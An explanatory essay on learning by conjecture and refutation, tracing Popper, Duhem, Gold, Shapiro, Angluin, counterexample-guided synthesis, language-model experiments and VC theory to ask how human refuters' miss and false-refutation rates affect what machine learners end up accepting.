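# Can humans reliably refute what machines conjecture?

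## Learning by conjecture and refutation, and what it asks of the refuter

Learning by conjecture and refutation means proposing an answer, looking for an error in it, and proposing a better one. Karl Popper (1902–1994) made the idea famous as an account of how science proceeds, and computer scientists have built learning systems on it since 1981. Today the answers often come from a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions and write code, and a person looks for the errors.

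Suppose somebody asks such a model for a program that identifies leap years. The model proposes one that returns "leap" for every year divisible by four. The person tries 2023 and 2024, gets the right results, and then tries 1900. The program returns "leap", but 1900 was not a leap year. The person reports this, and the model proposes a second program, which excludes years divisible by 100. It works for 1900 but fails for 2000, which was a leap year. The person reports this too, and the model writes a third program that follows the Gregorian rule, under which years divisible by four are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. The person tries a dozen more years, finds no errors, and starts using the program.

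Each of the three programs is a conjecture that the learner offers for testing, and the person is the refuter. The years 1900 and 2000 are counterexamples, cases in which a conjecture gives the wrong result. The refutations depended on the person knowing the calendar. Someone who believed that 1900 was a leap year would have accepted the first program. Someone who knew the exception for centuries, but not the exception to that exception, would have accepted the second program and rejected the third, which is correct. Unless the model has another source of knowledge about calendars, it cannot tell these mistaken reports from correct ones.

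### One counterexample and 199 agreeing cases

The first program, which checks only for divisibility by four, gives the right result for all 199 years from 1901 to 2099. A tester could try the birth year of every living person and find no fault. But the program wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year, and that one case is enough to refute it.

Popper built his philosophy of science on this asymmetry. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it, because the next one may be black. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, described testing as deductive throughout. The scientist derives from the theory a statement about a particular case, preferably one that rival theories contradict, and compares it with what happens. If the statement is false, so is the theory; otherwise the theory has passed, though it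 may fail a later test. Popper called a theory that had survived severe tests "corroborated", but he refused to call it true or even probable.

Philosophers have not generally accepted this as a full account of science. In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Norton credits Popper with rigour for trying to do without induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, but argues that successful sciences plainly use it. Biologists and climate scientists defended their fields against sceptics with long inductive arguments from the evidence. The dispute matters in practice to anyone who relies on a learning system. Someone who uses the leap-year program after a dozen good results is assuming that it will also work for untried years, and Popper's logic doesn't support that assumption because it only justifies rejecting programs that fail.

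### Wrong reports, and faults that lie elsewhere

Even the rejections are less secure than the swan example suggests. The asymmetry holds between statements, but the refuter's report of what was observed may be false. Popper called a report of this kind a "basic statement", meaning a statement that a particular observable event happened at a particular place and time. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) gave the example that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in the Volksgarten in Vienna between 10 and 11 in the morning on 16 May 1934. This statement contradicts "all swans are white", but Popper remarked in passing that it was untrue.

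The contradiction is enough to make the theory falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation would clash with it. Refuting the theory also requires somebody to accept the report. According to *Karl Popper's Theory of the Empirical Basis*, Popper held that people accept basic statements by a "free decision" and can neither justify them nor test them completely, a view that has long drawn criticism. He compared the decision to a jury's verdict. The court acts on the verdict as if it were fact, but the jury's agreement does not make it true, and a higher court may overturn it.

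A true report causes trouble too, because it leaves open what it refutes. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in the first years of the twentieth century, and Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, gives its logical form. To derive an observation *O* from a theory *T*, a physicist commonly needs a set of auxiliary assumptions *A* as well. The inference then runs:

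- If *T* and *A* are both true, then *O*.
- But *O* did not happen.
- So *T* and *A* are not both true.

The conclusion stops there. At least one member of the bundle is false, and logic gives no hint which.

Two episodes from astronomy show how much can depend on whether we blame a failed prediction on the theory or on an auxiliary assumption. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and blamed an auxiliary assumption, the number of planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted place. Mercury's closest point to the Sun was also shifting by about 41 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Leverrier again postulated an unknown planet, Vulcan, nearer to the Sun than Mercury, but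 nobody found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong. Einstein's 1915 theory of general relativity gave a shift of 42.89 seconds, well within the error of the measurement.

The two anomalies had looked much the same. Duhem thought that in such cases scientists must rely on what he called "good sense", a judgement that no rule of logic can replace. His own record gives little reason to trust it, since Gillies recounts that he rejected relativity in violent terms.

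The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument from physics to everything people believe. Ariew, in *The Duhem Thesis*, quotes his view that statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body", so that a sufficiently determined person can keep any one of them by changing enough of the others. The usual label, the Duhem–Quine thesis, combines Duhem's modest claim with Quine's sweeping one. Gillies thinks that Duhem's claim does not even cover all of physics, since enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute Kepler's law of elliptical orbits without other assumptions. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem never committed himself to the claim that any hypothesis can always be saved. Even Duhem's modest claim creates difficulties for a refuter.

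It applies to the leap-year program with little adjustment. Suppose the person finds a genuine Russian newspaper dated 29 February 1900 and reports it as a counterexample to the third program. The newspaper's date and the program are both correct, because Russia still used the Julian calendar in 1900, in which every fourth year is a leap year. The false assumption in the bundle is that the newspaper used the Gregorian calendar. In ordinary software work, the bundle also includes the test, the machine that ran it, and the tester's idea of what the program was for.

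Popper granted nearly all of this. Popper wrote that nobody can ever produce a conclusive disproof of a theory, since a defender can always call the experiment unreliable or the discrepancy merely apparent. Popper later complained that an entire literature had presented the point as an objection to him. His reply was that science needs rules of conduct in addition to logic, and he proposed several that bear on refuters:

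- Scientists may rescue a theory with a new auxiliary hypothesis only if the theory becomes more testable as a result. Neptune was a good repair by this standard, since it told observers where to point their telescopes. So was Vulcan, which failed the test. Popper's example of a bad one was the hypothesis of Fitzgerald and Lorentz that moving bodies contract, which in his view only restored the agreement between theory and experiment.
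- A few stray reports do not refute a theory. Scientists should take it as falsified only when they have found an effect that others can reproduce, and when the description of that effect has itself stood up to tests.
- Whoever puts a theory forward as scientific should be able to describe the conditions under which they would give it up. This blocks the reply that a black swan is no swan, because swans are by nature white.

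The rule about repairs also applies to machines. A model that responds to the report about 1900 by adding a line for that year alone will pass the test but still get 1800 and 2100 wrong.

Popper also pointed out that people can retest a refutation. To show how strong a refutation can be, he described the fall of J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, in which the positive charge filled the whole volume. Ernest Rutherford's students Geiger and Marsden fired alpha particles at very thin gold leaf and found that roughly one in 20,000 bounced back. Thomson's model did not strictly rule this out, but the effect recurred with statistical regularity. Rutherford, who had accepted the model until then, decided along with Niels Bohr and others that physics needed a new one.

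These replies seem good enough for physics, where many people can repeat an experiment over many years and argue about what went wrong. They help much less when one person has ten minutes to judge an answer on a screen. That person's verdict is a single report that nobody will reproduce, but most learning systems count it anyway.

### The general scheme and its two kinds of error

Stripped of swans and planets, the procedure has five parts.

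1. A set of possible hypotheses, for instance all programs that one can write in a given language.
2. A current conjecture, which the learner picks from the set.
3. A verdict. The refuter examines the conjecture and reports either that no fault has turned up or that the conjecture is wrong, if possible with a counterexample: an input *x* together with the correct result *y*.
4. A revision. After a counterexample, the learner discards every hypothesis that gives something other than *y* for the input *x*, and picks a new conjecture from those that remain.
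5. A stopping rule, such as a fixed number of tests without a fault, or the end of the refuter's time or patience.

Ehud Shapiro had a system of this type working by 1981, and later systems vary the parts considerably. The stopping rule deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The program that checks only for divisibility by four is wrong for three years in every 400, so a tester who tries a dozen years at random will miss the error about 91% of the time. The person in the example did better because they knew where calendar rules tend to fail.

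Theorists often replace the refuter with an oracle, a source of answers that they assume is never wrong. This assumption matters a lot in step 4, where one false report can make the learner permanently discard the correct hypothesis.

Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, define two standards of refutation for a method that reads an endless stream of data item by item. The method refutes a hypothesis "with certainty" if, however the data come in, it eventually rejects the hypothesis when it is false and never rejects it when it is true. Both conditions are necessary, because a method could meet the first by rejecting everything and the second by rejecting nothing. Under the weaker standard, refutation in the limit, the method may change its verdict any number of times, as long as it settles permanently on rejection when the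 hypothesis is false and does not settle there when it is true. A user of such a method never knows whether the current verdict is final.

Their main result is that a computer can refute with certainty some theories that fix every future observation, even though no computer can work out what those theories predict. So a refuter doesn't always need to be able to derive a theory's predictions to refute it. This is encouraging in principle, but the method in the proof is given unlimited time and error-free data, which a human refuter doesn't have.

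A human refuter can make two kinds of error, one for each half of the definition. A missed error is a wrong conjecture that the refuter accepts, and the miss rate is the share of wrong conjectures accepted. A false refutation is a correct conjecture that the refuter rejects, and the false-refutation rate is the share of correct conjectures rejected. Whether humans can reliably refute what machines conjecture depends on both rates, and a single accuracy figure can hide the answer. If a model is wrong once in twenty times, a person who accepts everything it produces will give the right verdict 95 percent of the time but have a miss rate of 100 percent.

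Neither definition covers a refuter who rejects a wrong conjecture for a wrong reason. For example, someone might reject the first leap-year program because it returns "leap" for 2000. The program is wrong, but 2000 was a leap year, so the counterexample is false, and a learner that trusts it will revise in the wrong direction. When refuters give reasons as well as verdicts, someone has to check the reasons too.

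### What a person may have to refute

How hard the job is depends a great deal on what the machine has put forward.

A general rule, such as the leap-year program, is the easiest kind of conjecture to refute. One counterexample is enough, and the refuter need not understand how the rule works. But the refuter must find the counterexample and know the right result for it.

A single answer, such as "this patient has pneumonia" or "this contract is void", is a claim about one case, so the refuter can't look for a counterexample in other cases. The refuter must either know the answer independently or find a step in the supporting argument that fails. But a bad argument can still have a true conclusion, so someone who rejects the answer because of a bad step may be rejecting a correct answer.

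Models also recommend actions whose effects come later, such as a town closing one of its two schools or a company replacing its payroll software. The facts that would show the advice to be bad do not exist yet when the person has to decide, so the person is judging a forecast. Waiting for the results helps only partly, because nobody can run the same ten years again with both schools open. That one decision therefore cannot meet Popper's condition of a reproducible effect, although people may learn something about the adviser from a long record of similar decisions.

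Much of the human checking that goes into language models is graded approval rather than refutation. In training on human feedback, developers adjust a model so that its outputs get higher ratings from people, or from a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings. When they do this by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a score as the reward, it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater typically sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, so one answer wins even if both are wrong. The rater also doesn't have to look for a counterexample. A rater who likes the tidy layout of the first leap-year program, tries 2024 and moves on has done what the procedure requires, and the training then pushes the model towards more programs of that kind.

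Refuting a machine's conjectures becomes harder when the machine knows more than the person judging them. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a judge supervise a system more capable than the judge. The judge is whoever gives the final verdict, with or without help. Help may come from other models, for example as a written list of faults in an answer. Such methods need to be evaluated on both error rates, because help that only makes a judge more suspicious of everything will lower the miss rate but also lead the judge to reject more correct answers.

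## Learning systems built on refutation

E. Mark Gold published the first mathematical theory of learning by refutation in 1967, partly to understand how a child could learn a grammar from examples. Gold's learner reads one example at a time and after each one guesses the rule behind them. Only further examples, not a person, can refute a guess. The learner identifies the rule "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

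A simple way for a learner to do this is to list all possible rules in a fixed order and always output the first one that agrees with every example so far. If the correct rule is number 5,000, some example will eventually contradict each wrong rule before it, and the learner will settle on number 5,000 or an equivalent rule earlier in the list. But nobody can tell which guess is the final one, a weakness this method shares with Kelly and Schulte's refutation in the limit.

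The method assumes that the examples contain no errors and that every possible case turns up eventually, including cases where the answer is "no". Suppose the stream contains only leap years, such as 1996, 2000 and 2004. The rule "every year divisible by four" will always fit, because 1900, which is divisible by four but was not a leap year, never appears. Gold proved more generally that if the possible rules include every finite set and at least one infinite set, no learner can identify all of them from positive examples alone.

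Working through a list is also too slow to be practical. An alphabet of 30 symbols yields about 3.5 × 10²⁹ strings of length 20, and when an example refutes one program, the learner just moves on to the next. Later systems are designed to learn more from each refutation, and most require more from the refuter.

### Tracing a contradiction to one false clause

In *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts*, Shapiro (1981) based a learning algorithm explicitly on Popper's conjectures and refutations and proved that it identifies a broad range of theories in the limit. Its implementation, the Model Inference System, works with logic programs, which are sets of clauses that each derive a conclusion from conditions, such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z". The system compares what the current program implies with statements that an oracle has declared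 true or false.

A program can fail this comparison in two ways. If it implies something false, it is too strong, and the system finds a false clause and removes it. If it fails to imply something true, it is too weak, and the system adds a more specific version of a clause it removed earlier. The system starts with a contradiction, which implies everything, and replaces it with increasingly specific clauses.

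Finding the false clause is the hard part because, as in Duhem's problem, a false result shows that something in the program is wrong but not what. Shapiro's solution was to ask about the intermediate steps.

1. Run the program again and record the derivation as a tree. The false result goes at the top, and beneath each result go the results from which a clause derived it.
2. Ask the oracle about the results directly beneath the false one.
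3. If one of them is false, move down to it and repeat step 2.
4. If all of them are true, stop. The clause at this point has derived a false conclusion from true premises, so the clause is false.

The search must end because the tree is finite and a result at the bottom has nothing beneath it that could have caused the error.

*A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) works through Shapiro's own example, a faulty sorting program. The program takes the first number in a list as a pivot and splits the rest into a "small" pile of numbers no larger than the pivot and a "large" pile of the others. It then sorts each pile and joins the results. Given the list [2, 1], it should return [1, 2], but it returns [2, 1].

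The oracle needs to answer only two questions. The first is whether splitting [1] around the pivot 2 should give an empty small pile and a large pile containing 1. It should not, because 1 is smaller than 2. The second is whether splitting an empty list around 2 should give two empty piles, and it should. The fault therefore lies in the clause that derived the wrong split from the correct one. That clause puts the next number in the large pile without checking that it is larger than the pivot, and adding the missing condition repairs the program.

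This answers Duhem, but it depends on an oracle that knows the truth about every intermediate result as well as the final one. Leverrier, for example, had no such oracle to tell him how many planets there were.

### The programmer as oracle

The tracing procedure proved useful without the rest of the learning system. A programmer usually knows what each part of a program is supposed to do, and so can act as the oracle when the program goes wrong. Shapiro proposed this in 1982 as algorithmic debugging, and others later adapted it to languages such as Haskell, Pascal and Java, and to database queries. During the search for the bug, the programmer only has to say whether particular results are as expected, without reading the code.

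The number of questions depends on the order in which the debugger asks them. Shapiro's simplest strategy starts at the bottom of the tree and may ask about nearly every step. A better one, "divide and query", picks a result with about half of the remaining tree beneath it. If the programmer rejects that result, the debugger searches below it; otherwise it drops the result and everything beneath. A computation with a million steps then needs about 20 questions if the tree divides evenly. Dropping an accepted result is safe even if two errors beneath it cancelled each other out, because the wrong result at the top must then also have a cause elsewhere.

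Some of the twenty questions are hard. When a program leaves out an answer, the programmer has to judge whether a whole set of answers is complete, rather than judge one wrong answer by itself. Caballero and colleagues describe almost unreadable questions about nested functions, and questions about code that the programmer never wrote, because the debugger had rewritten the program's loops as new functions. Many debuggers therefore let the programmer reply "don't know". Some also accept "inadmissible", for a computation that should never have received its input.

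According to the survey, algorithmic debugging has yet to move from universities to industry, despite many attempts to build mature tools. The method is backed by a proof, and its oracle is often the person who wrote the program, but it still did not become ordinary practice. The survey doesn't establish how much of this is due to the difficulty of the questions and how much to slow or limited tools.

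Tutoring systems use the same procedure as debugging, but to find a student's mistakes. They run a program that is known to be correct and put the questions to the student. Since no clause is false, the search ends at the function that the student has misunderstood. In debugging, the designer trusts the person's answers instead of the program, so the same result indicates a fault in the program.

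### Questions to a teacher who knows the answer

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) compared several kinds of question a learner can ask, two of which have become standard. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular case belongs to the concept. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample. "Was 1900 a leap year?" is a membership query, and "Is this leap-year program right for every year?" is an equivalence query.

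Angluin's best-known algorithm, L\* (1987), uses both kinds of query to learn regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a finite number of states can recognise. Suppose the target is the set of strings of *a*s and *b*s whose number of *a*s is a multiple of three. The learner starts with membership queries about short strings. The empty string and *b* belong, since both contain zero *a*s and zero is a multiple of three, but *a*, *aa* and *ab* do not. The simplest machine that fits these answers accepts exactly the strings with no *a* in them, and the learner submits it as an equivalence query.

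The teacher returns the counterexample *aaa*, which eliminates the first machine and also shows what it got wrong. That machine treated *a* and *aa* alike, since neither belongs to the language. But adding another *a* to each gives *aa*, which doesn't belong, and *aaa*, which does, so the machine needs separate states for them. After a few more membership queries, the learner builds a three-state machine, and the teacher confirms that it is correct.

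The number of queries L\* needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. Membership queries alone cannot identify the language, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers. The learner could in principle use only equivalence queries by going through Gold's list, but that would again take too long.

Some simpler concepts need only equivalence queries. In a 1990 paper, Angluin gave the example of rules made up of requirements, each met by satisfying any one of at most *k* conditions ("has a licence or is over 21"). The learner can start by conjecturing that every possible requirement applies. Each counterexample is then a case that the true rule accepts and the conjecture rejects, so the learner removes all the requirements that the case violates. With ten yes-or-no features and *k* = 2, there are 200 possible requirements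 and about 10⁶⁰ ways of combining them. The learner needs at most 200 counterexamples, because each one removes at least one requirement.

de la Higuera (2014), in *Learning with queries*, uses the standard name for an oracle that answers both membership and equivalence queries, the "minimally adequate teacher". For a human being the minimum is rather high. Anyone who knows that 1900 was not a leap year can answer the membership query. To answer the equivalence query, a person has to find a year for which the program fails or guarantee that none exists.

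A learner can do without that guarantee if being approximately right is enough. Angluin compared equivalence queries with Leslie Valiant's standard, under which the learner only has to be probably and approximately correct on random cases. Instead of making an equivalence query, the learner checks its hypothesis against random cases. A hypothesis that is wrong in a share ε of cases passes *m* such checks with probability (1 − ε)^*m*, so about ln(1/δ)/ε checks keep the risk of missing the fault below δ. The first leap-year program makes three errors in 400 years, so we would need to check about 400 random years to have a 95 percent chance of catching one, and someone would have to know the right answer for each year.

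### A solver in place of the teacher

In counterexample-guided program synthesis, which Armando Solar-Lezama and others developed in the 2000s, software answers the equivalence query. A person writes a specification, a condition that defines which outputs are acceptable for each input. One component proposes a program that meets the condition on a small set of inputs. A solver, which is software that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, then looks for an input on which the program violates the condition. If it finds one, that input joins the set and the first component proposes another program. If it proves that none exists, the program is finished.

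For example, the task might be to write a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers *x* and *y*. The specification requires the output to be at least *x*, at least *y*, and equal to one of them. The first proposal might be "return *x*", for which the solver returns the counterexample *x* = 0, *y* = 1. The second, "return *y*", handles that input correctly but fails on the solver's next counterexample, *x* = 1, *y* = 0. The third, "return *x* if *x* is at least *y*, otherwise return *y*", is accepted because the solver proves that it meets the specification for every pair of numbers.

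A dozen easy tests could never give that assurance, and no person had to look for the counterexamples. The solver may run out of time on harder problems, but when it finishes, its verdict covers every input. However, it checks the program only against the specification, which a person still has to write. If the person forgets the third condition, the solver will accept a program that ignores the signs of the two numbers and adds them. For 3 and 5, that program returns 8, which meets the other two conditions because it is at least 3 and at least 5.

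### A program named Popper finds the last element

In *Learning programs by learning from failures*, Cropper and Morel (2020) present Popper, a system that learns logic programs. They write that Karl Popper's idea of falsification inspired their approach, as it had inspired Shapiro's. The system refutes candidate programs by testing them against a fixed set of examples that a person has labelled positive or negative in advance, so nobody answers questions while it runs.

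In each round, Popper generates a program, tests it on the examples and, if it fails, infers which other programs must also fail. If the program misses a positive example, it is too specific. Adding conditions can only make it cover less, so Popper discards all versions with added conditions. If the program produces a negative example, it is too general, and Popper discards all versions with added alternatives, because these can only cover more. Popper identifies these versions by comparing the text of the clauses, without running them.

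Cropper and Morel illustrate this with finding the last element of a list. In the positive examples, the last letter of *laura* is *a* and the last letter of *penelope* is *e*. The negative examples rule out *m* as the last letter of *emma* and *e* as the last letter of *james*. Popper may use the operations "head" (the first element), "tail" (the list without its first element), "reverse" and "empty". For simplicity, the example starts with only eight candidates.

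| | Candidate for "B is the last element of A" | Meaning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | head(A,B) | the first element | tested, too specific |
| 2 | head(A,B), empty(A) | the first element of an empty list | falls with 1 |
| 3 | tail(A,C), head(C,B) | the second element | tested, too general |
| 4 | reverse(A,C), head(C,B) | the first element of the reversed list | tested, correct |
| 5 | head(A,B), reverse(A,C), head(C,B) | the first element, if it is also the last | falls with 1 |
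| 6 | candidate 3 or candidate 4 | the second element or the last | falls with 3 |
| 7 | candidate 3, or tail(A,C), tail(C,D), head(D,B) | the second element or the third | falls with 3 |
| 8 | reverse(A,C), tail(C,D), head(D,B), or tail(A,C), reverse(C,D), head(D,B) | the second-to-last element, or the last element of the tail | never tested |

Popper first tries the rule "the first element". This gives *l* for *laura* and *p* for *penelope*, so it misses both positive examples. Candidates 2 and 5 add conditions to the same rule, so they can't produce the missing answers either, and Popper removes them.

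The next rule, "the second element", gets both positive examples right by coincidence, because the second and last letters of *laura* are both *a* and those of *penelope* are both *e*. Only *emma* shows that the rule is wrong, since its second letter is *m* and its last is *a*. Candidates 6 and 7 both contain the second-element rule as an alternative, so they also produce *m* for *emma*. Popper therefore removes them both, even though the other half of candidate 6 is the correct rule.

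Two candidates are left. Popper tries "the first element of the reversed list", finds that it agrees with all four examples, and returns it. Candidate 8 would have failed too, because the second-to-last letters of *emma* and *james* are the letters the negative examples rule out.

Three tests were enough for eight candidates, a modest saving. But the constraints greatly improved learning in the first two of Cropper and Morel's experiments, where the possible programs were built from about 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ rules. If its search space contains a program that fits the examples, Popper returns one of the smallest such programs.

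Labelling four names takes no expertise, but the choice of names matters as much as the labels. Without the example about *emma*, the second-element rule would have passed every test, and Popper would have returned it. Popper also takes every label as true. Cropper and Morel note that this version cannot handle mislabelled examples (noise), although some older systems of the same kind can.

### Language models that learn from counterexamples

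All these learners reliably discard a refuted hypothesis because they compute which hypotheses remain. A large language model instead generates its next guess as text, with the counterexamples in its input, and that guess may still contradict them. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) measured how well such models learn from refutation in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*.

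The task was to find a hidden regular expression, a pattern that describes a regular language. The pattern *a(b|c)\**, for instance, matches an *a* followed by any number of *b*s and *c*s in any order. In each round the model proposed a pattern, and a teacher program compared it with the hidden one. The teacher can do this exactly by converting both patterns into finite machines and building a third machine for the strings on which they disagree. It then returned some of those strings as counterexamples, sorted into those the proposed pattern wrongly left out and those it wrongly included.

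Many of the counterexamples were "clustered", so that a single pattern such as *S[0-9]#run* stood for ten strings that failed for the same reason. In the full version of the method, the model also received its earlier reasoning and had to explain what had gone wrong. A "repair loop" then checked each new pattern against all the counterexamples so far and sent it back if it contradicted any.

Liu and colleagues compared this full version with one that made a single attempt per round and had no explanation or repair loop, and with a baseline that showed the model only randomly chosen labelled strings. They graded difficulty by how deeply the pattern nests repetitions. The simple patterns used three letters, and the extended ones allowed more operators, such as counted repetition and negation.

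| Patterns | Random strings only | Counterexamples, single attempt | Counterexamples, explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, depth 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Simple, depth 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| Simple, depth 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended, depth 1 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 84.1% |
| Extended, depth 2 | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

On the hardest simple patterns, counterexamples with explanation and repair raised the number of runs in which gpt-oss-120b, an open model, found the hidden pattern from 2 to 24 out of 63 (38.1 percent). GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting found the pattern in 85.7 percent of runs with the full method.

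Clustered counterexamples also worked better than individual strings. At depth 2, the full method succeeded in 85.7 percent of runs with clusters and 47.6 percent with individual strings. Each condition had only 21 runs, but clusters had the same advantage at other depths and in the extended patterns. Unlike a single string, a cluster shows which feature of the string caused the failure.

The repair loop helped more than the explanations. Liu and colleagues observed that models often returned invalid patterns or patterns that contradicted counterexamples they had already received. At depth 3, removing the loop lowered success from 76.2 to 66.7 percent, while removing the explanations made no difference. Generating ten candidates at once and keeping the best did not beat a single attempt, so producing more conjectures did not replace checking them against earlier counterexamples.

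In these experiments, the teacher knew the hidden pattern and never returned a false counterexample. Liu and colleagues point out that a teacher could work without knowing the answer, for instance from test cases or known constraints, but they did not test this. The experiments show that language models can make good use of correct refutations, but leave open where those refutations would come from when nobody knows the answer.

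### Two measures of how easily a theory can fail

Statisticians reached a related idea by asking when a rule that fits past data will also fit new data. They found that it depends on how many different datasets the learner could have fitted. If it could have fitted any dataset, its fit to the data at hand is no evidence that it will fit new data. This resembles Popper's complaint about theories that no observation could contradict. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, who was one of the founders of the statistical theory, compared the two ideas in detail in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009).

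Its central quantity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. A class of rules "shatters" a set of points if, however each point is labeled plus or minus, some rule in the class separates the pluses from the minuses. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension three, because they can shatter three points that form a triangle but no set of four points. If four points are the corners of a square, for example, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other.

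Popper had defined his own "dimension" in 1934. A theory has dimension *d* if no set of *d* observations can falsify it, but some set of *d* + 1 observations can. For example, the theory that a straight line separates the pluses from the minuses has dimension two, because a line can always separate two points but cannot separate three points in a row marked plus, minus, plus.

The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can shatter in some arrangement. Popper's dimension is one less than the smallest number of points that the class fails to shatter in some arrangement. For flat boundaries in a space of *n* dimensions, the VC dimension is *n* + 1 while Popper's stays at two, so the gap widens as *n* grows.

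Corfield and colleagues find that Popper did not apply his own definition consistently. He gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of five, apparently by counting adjustable parameters, although three positions in a straight line would falsify it. He also regarded sine curves as simple. A rule that assigns plus or minus according to the sign of sin(*bx*) has only one adjustable number, *b*, but large enough values of *b* let it shatter arbitrarily large sets of points. Its VC dimension is therefore infinite, which makes it about as far from falsifiable, in the statistical sense, as a rule can be.

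A wider domain also affects the two measures in opposite ways. Popper thought a theory about all heavenly bodies was more falsifiable than one about planets, because there are more places to look for a failure. In the statistical theory, a larger domain contains more sets of points that the class might shatter, so the VC dimension can rise but not fall.

The VC dimension earns its keep by providing a guarantee. In one standard form, if a class has VC dimension *h* and a learner fits a rule from it to *n* random cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

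error on new cases ≤ error on the *n* cases + √((*h*(ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / *n*)

*Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* gives the example of a flat boundary that separates men from women by weight, height and waist size, for which *h* is four. With a sample of 10,000 people and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.065. If the boundary misclassifies 10 percent of the sample, we can be 95 percent confident that it will misclassify at most 16.5 percent of new people. This holds only if the new people come from the same population and somebody has labelled the sample correctly.

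Popper had no account of how far to trust a well-tested theory's next prediction. Corfield and colleagues think a measure of probable accuracy might have filled that gap without requiring him to call theories probable. They also suggest, more charitably, that Popper was describing a different activity, in which the scientist seeks out refuting cases instead of waiting for a random sample. After finding a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, the scientist looks for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. The three would lie on a straight line with the man in the middle, so no flat boundary could separate the sexes without error.

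Yevgeny Seldin and Bernhard Schölkopf developed this suggestion in 2013. They argued that falsification is active, while the supervised learning that VC theory describes is passive because the examples come from a fixed source. They found closer counterparts to Popper's dimension in the theory of membership queries, where the learner chooses which cases to ask about. One is the exclusion dimension, which *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) includes among the quantities researchers have used to work out how many queries a learner needs.

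The difference is clear for a rule with a single threshold, such as "payments above a certain amount need a second signature". If the threshold is one of 1,000 possible amounts, a learner that chooses its questions can halve the range with each one and find the threshold in ten questions. Most random payments would fall far from the threshold and add nothing. Similarly, the years 1900 and 2000 expose both faulty leap-year programs, while 400 random years leave a one-in-twenty chance of missing the first. But the VC guarantee does not extend to hand-picked cases, because they don't come from the same source as the cases the program will handle in use. If a person chooses a few tests and finds no fault, the guarantee doesn't limit how often the program will be wrong.

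## What a refuter's mistakes do to the result

Nearly all the learners in the previous section treat the refuter's reports as true, and a single false report can ruin their results. Cropper and Morel's program Popper found the rule for the last element of a list from four labelled examples. If the person labelling them mistakenly marks *a* as a wrong last letter for *laura*, Popper deletes the correct rule, because it returns *a*. The other seven candidates fail too, so Popper ends with nothing, and the person can see that something is wrong. If the person instead marks *m* as a correct last letter for *emma*, Popper returns the rule "the second element" without any warning, because that rule agrees with all four labels.

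Later tests can correct the acceptance of a wrong rule, but deletion is final because the learner never proposes a deleted rule again. The risk of losing a true rule grows with the number of counterexamples reported. Angluin's learner of requirements may need up to 200 counterexamples for ten features, and a single false one can permanently remove a true requirement. If each counterexample has a one percent chance of being false, the chance that all 200 are true is 13 percent.

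### How many accepted conjectures are wrong

A person who judges one answer after another, without deleting anything, faces a simpler problem. Let *p* be the share of conjectures that are correct, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-refutation rate. Wrong conjectures that the refuter accepts make up (1 − *p*)*m* of the total, and correct ones that the refuter accepts make up *p*(1 − *f*). So among accepted conjectures:

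share that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*m* / [(1 − *p*)*m* + *p*(1 − *f*)]

If *p* = 0.2, *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, a refuter given 1,000 conjectures accepts 160 of the 800 wrong ones and 180 of the 200 correct ones. The refuter judges 820 of the 1,000 correctly, but 160 of the 340 accepted conjectures, or 47 percent, are wrong.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to do mathematics, uses the same formula with *f* = 0, which assumes no false refutations. In the example, removing all false refutations lowers the share of accepted conjectures that are wrong only to 44 percent, while halving the miss rate instead lowers it to 31 percent. The learner's accuracy matters more than either. With the same refuter, 2 percent of accepted conjectures are wrong if the learner is right nine times in ten, and 92 percent are wrong if it is right once in fifty. A good record on easy questions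 is therefore weak evidence of reliability on hard ones, even if the refuter's error rates stay the same.

It may seem that a patient user could do better by asking again after every rejection. But if the proposals are independent, each attempt has a 16 percent chance of ending in a wrong accepted answer, an 18 percent chance of ending in a correct one, and a 66 percent chance of leading to another attempt. The chance that the whole process ends in a wrong answer is

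0.16 × (1 + 0.66 + 0.66² + …) = 0.16 / 0.34 = 47%

Retrying gets the user an answer more often, but the answer is just as likely to be wrong.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that when a model writes programs until one passes a set of automatic tests, retrying can raise accuracy only up to a limit, because the tests let some faulty programs through. Some weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by a stronger model, however many attempts they had.

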